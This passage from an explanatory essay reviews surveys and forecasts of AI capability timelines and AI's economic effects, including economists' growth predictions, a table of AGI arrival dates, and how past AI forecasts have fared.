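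The price of AI could also help explain the modest forecasts. In the scenario, an AI can cost as much as the professional it replaces, and a firm that replaces a $60,000 clerk with a $60,000 AI saves nothing. At that price, growth explodes in Erdil and Besiroglu's model only if the economy saves more than half its output. But computing would probably keep getting cheaper after 2030, so price explains a modest forecast for 2030 better than one for 2049.

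Slow adoption has a similar problem. If potential output grew by 30 per cent a year, actual output would more than double within a decade, even at the slow pace of adoption that Cunningham assumes. An economist who accepts the whole scenario but expects 3.5 per cent growth must also think that potential output would grow quite slowly, or that adoption would not speed up as its rewards grew.

The survey's website displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their answers too close to those data. That and a weaker reading of the scenario could together explain most of the puzzle, but we can't tell from the published answers how much each contributed.

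### What the economists disagree about

In 2025 Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16 per cent of the variation, while disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

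The 0.3 per cent is so low partly because the economists expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. The variation that comes from disagreement about AI's abilities depends on the square of that difference. If they had expected a difference of ten points, the same disagreement would have added a hundred times as much variation, more than their disagreement about AI's effects adds now. Karger and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about these economists, but it doesn't show that the pace of AI progress is unimportant to someone who expects a large effect.

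The institute repeated a shorter version in February 2026 with a different sample. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance instead of 10, but still expected growth of 2.5 per cent for 2025–29. The forecast for the late 2040s was somewhat higher, at 3.0 per cent.

### When AGI will arrive

Forecasts of AGI's arrival range from 2027 to the next century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of the institute's regular panel of AI experts. Sarma and colleagues summarise a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), posted on 10 November 2026, gives the AI Futures Project's latest dates. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts, including one from the investor Nathan Benaich's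 annual State of AI Report. The dates below for two long-running questions on the forecasting website Metaculus come from its July 2026 list.

| Forecast | Made | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose, on their own, over the world's best human team without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
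| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system that passes a harder list, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
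| AI Impacts, all labour | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The median expert on the panel gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, and the panel's midpoint date of 2050 assumes that it does. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the overall probability passes 50 per cent only after that date.

The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording can matter. Its dates for tasks and jobs are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Cost or slow adoption might explain some of the gap, but people also seem to answer differently when they think about jobs rather than tasks. Sarma and colleagues add that different ways of asking can change the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so the three-year difference between AI Impacts' 2047 and the panel's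 2050 means very little.

In that survey, the expected speed of progress affects forecasts less than definitions do, but still a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier, although the definition did not change. Definitions also do not explain all the disagreement between individuals. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

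The AI Futures Project's latest change was also about speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, had given a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher, as the project defines it, would exist before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, all the forecasters who wrote the project's update expected one in 2027. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. Their forecast also relies on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, which is highly uncertain.

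*Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 review of the reactions to METR's report, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50 per cent, but not far below. It argues that if nobody slows AI down, it would be surprising for nothing close to this to exist by the end of 2028. It also warns that some people are overreacting, since the AI companies had already described much the same pace. Both forecasts are about automating AI research, not about robots soon doing physical work such as plumbing.

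### How past forecasts have done

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, as Williams recounts. Events with a 2.3 per cent chance happen about once in 43 cases, so a single miss proves little about the forecasters' accuracy.

Other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Todd's own 2025 forecasts, which critics had called hype, were also too slow.

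AI progressed unusually fast during part of those 18 months. Forecasters who extended the earlier trend would all have underestimated progress for the same reason, so their many errors are closer to one shared mistake than to independent failures. If progress slowed, the company leaders' forecasts could be the least accurate in the next review.

Mathematics gives another example. In Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance were the same in each of the 15 years, it would be about 6 per cent a year. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result within a year, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. The early result doesn't make the 60 per cent forecast wrong, but the panel probably expected to wait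 much longer.

People who expected fast progress have a mixed record too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Naam finds that it greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI. But Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, the speedup of AI research from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may therefore have overestimated how fast AI would improve at everyday work but underestimated how fast its contribution to research would grow.

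The State of AI Report graded its ten predictions from the previous year, which most forecasters don't do, and counted two right, five partly right and three wrong. But Lee points out that its prediction of AGI in 2027 doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would count as a miss. Most forecasts about AGI have not yet come due. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five types of expert, found that every group had come to expect AGI sooner in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

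### From AI's abilities to economic growth

A forecaster's good record on AI's abilities is weak evidence that their forecasts of its economic effects will be accurate. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was much more accurate about technology than about society. An engineer can extend a trend in computing power without knowing how voters, insurers or hospital managers will respond, but the economic effects depend partly on those responses.

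The economists' underestimates of AI would also have a limited effect on their growth forecasts. If they became certain of the rapid scenario, they would raise their forecast for the late 2040s only from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent. Their growth forecasts could therefore be right even if they were badly wrong about mathematics, or could be wrong for an unrelated reason.

Their forecasts for the rapid scenario will also be hard to score, because if AI progresses more slowly, nobody will find out what growth would have been. Answering conditional questions seems to be a separate skill, at least for machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast might not isolate AI's effect,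 since a world with rapid AI progress could differ from a slow one in many other ways.

Superforecasters cited past growth as the main reason for their forecasts, and no other group ranked it as highly. Relying on past trends usually works well for American growth, which has changed slowly for decades, but a similar habit may have misled superforecasters about the olympiad. A forecaster who predicts 2.5 per cent every year will have a good record until growth changes, so that record can't show whether AI is about to change growth.
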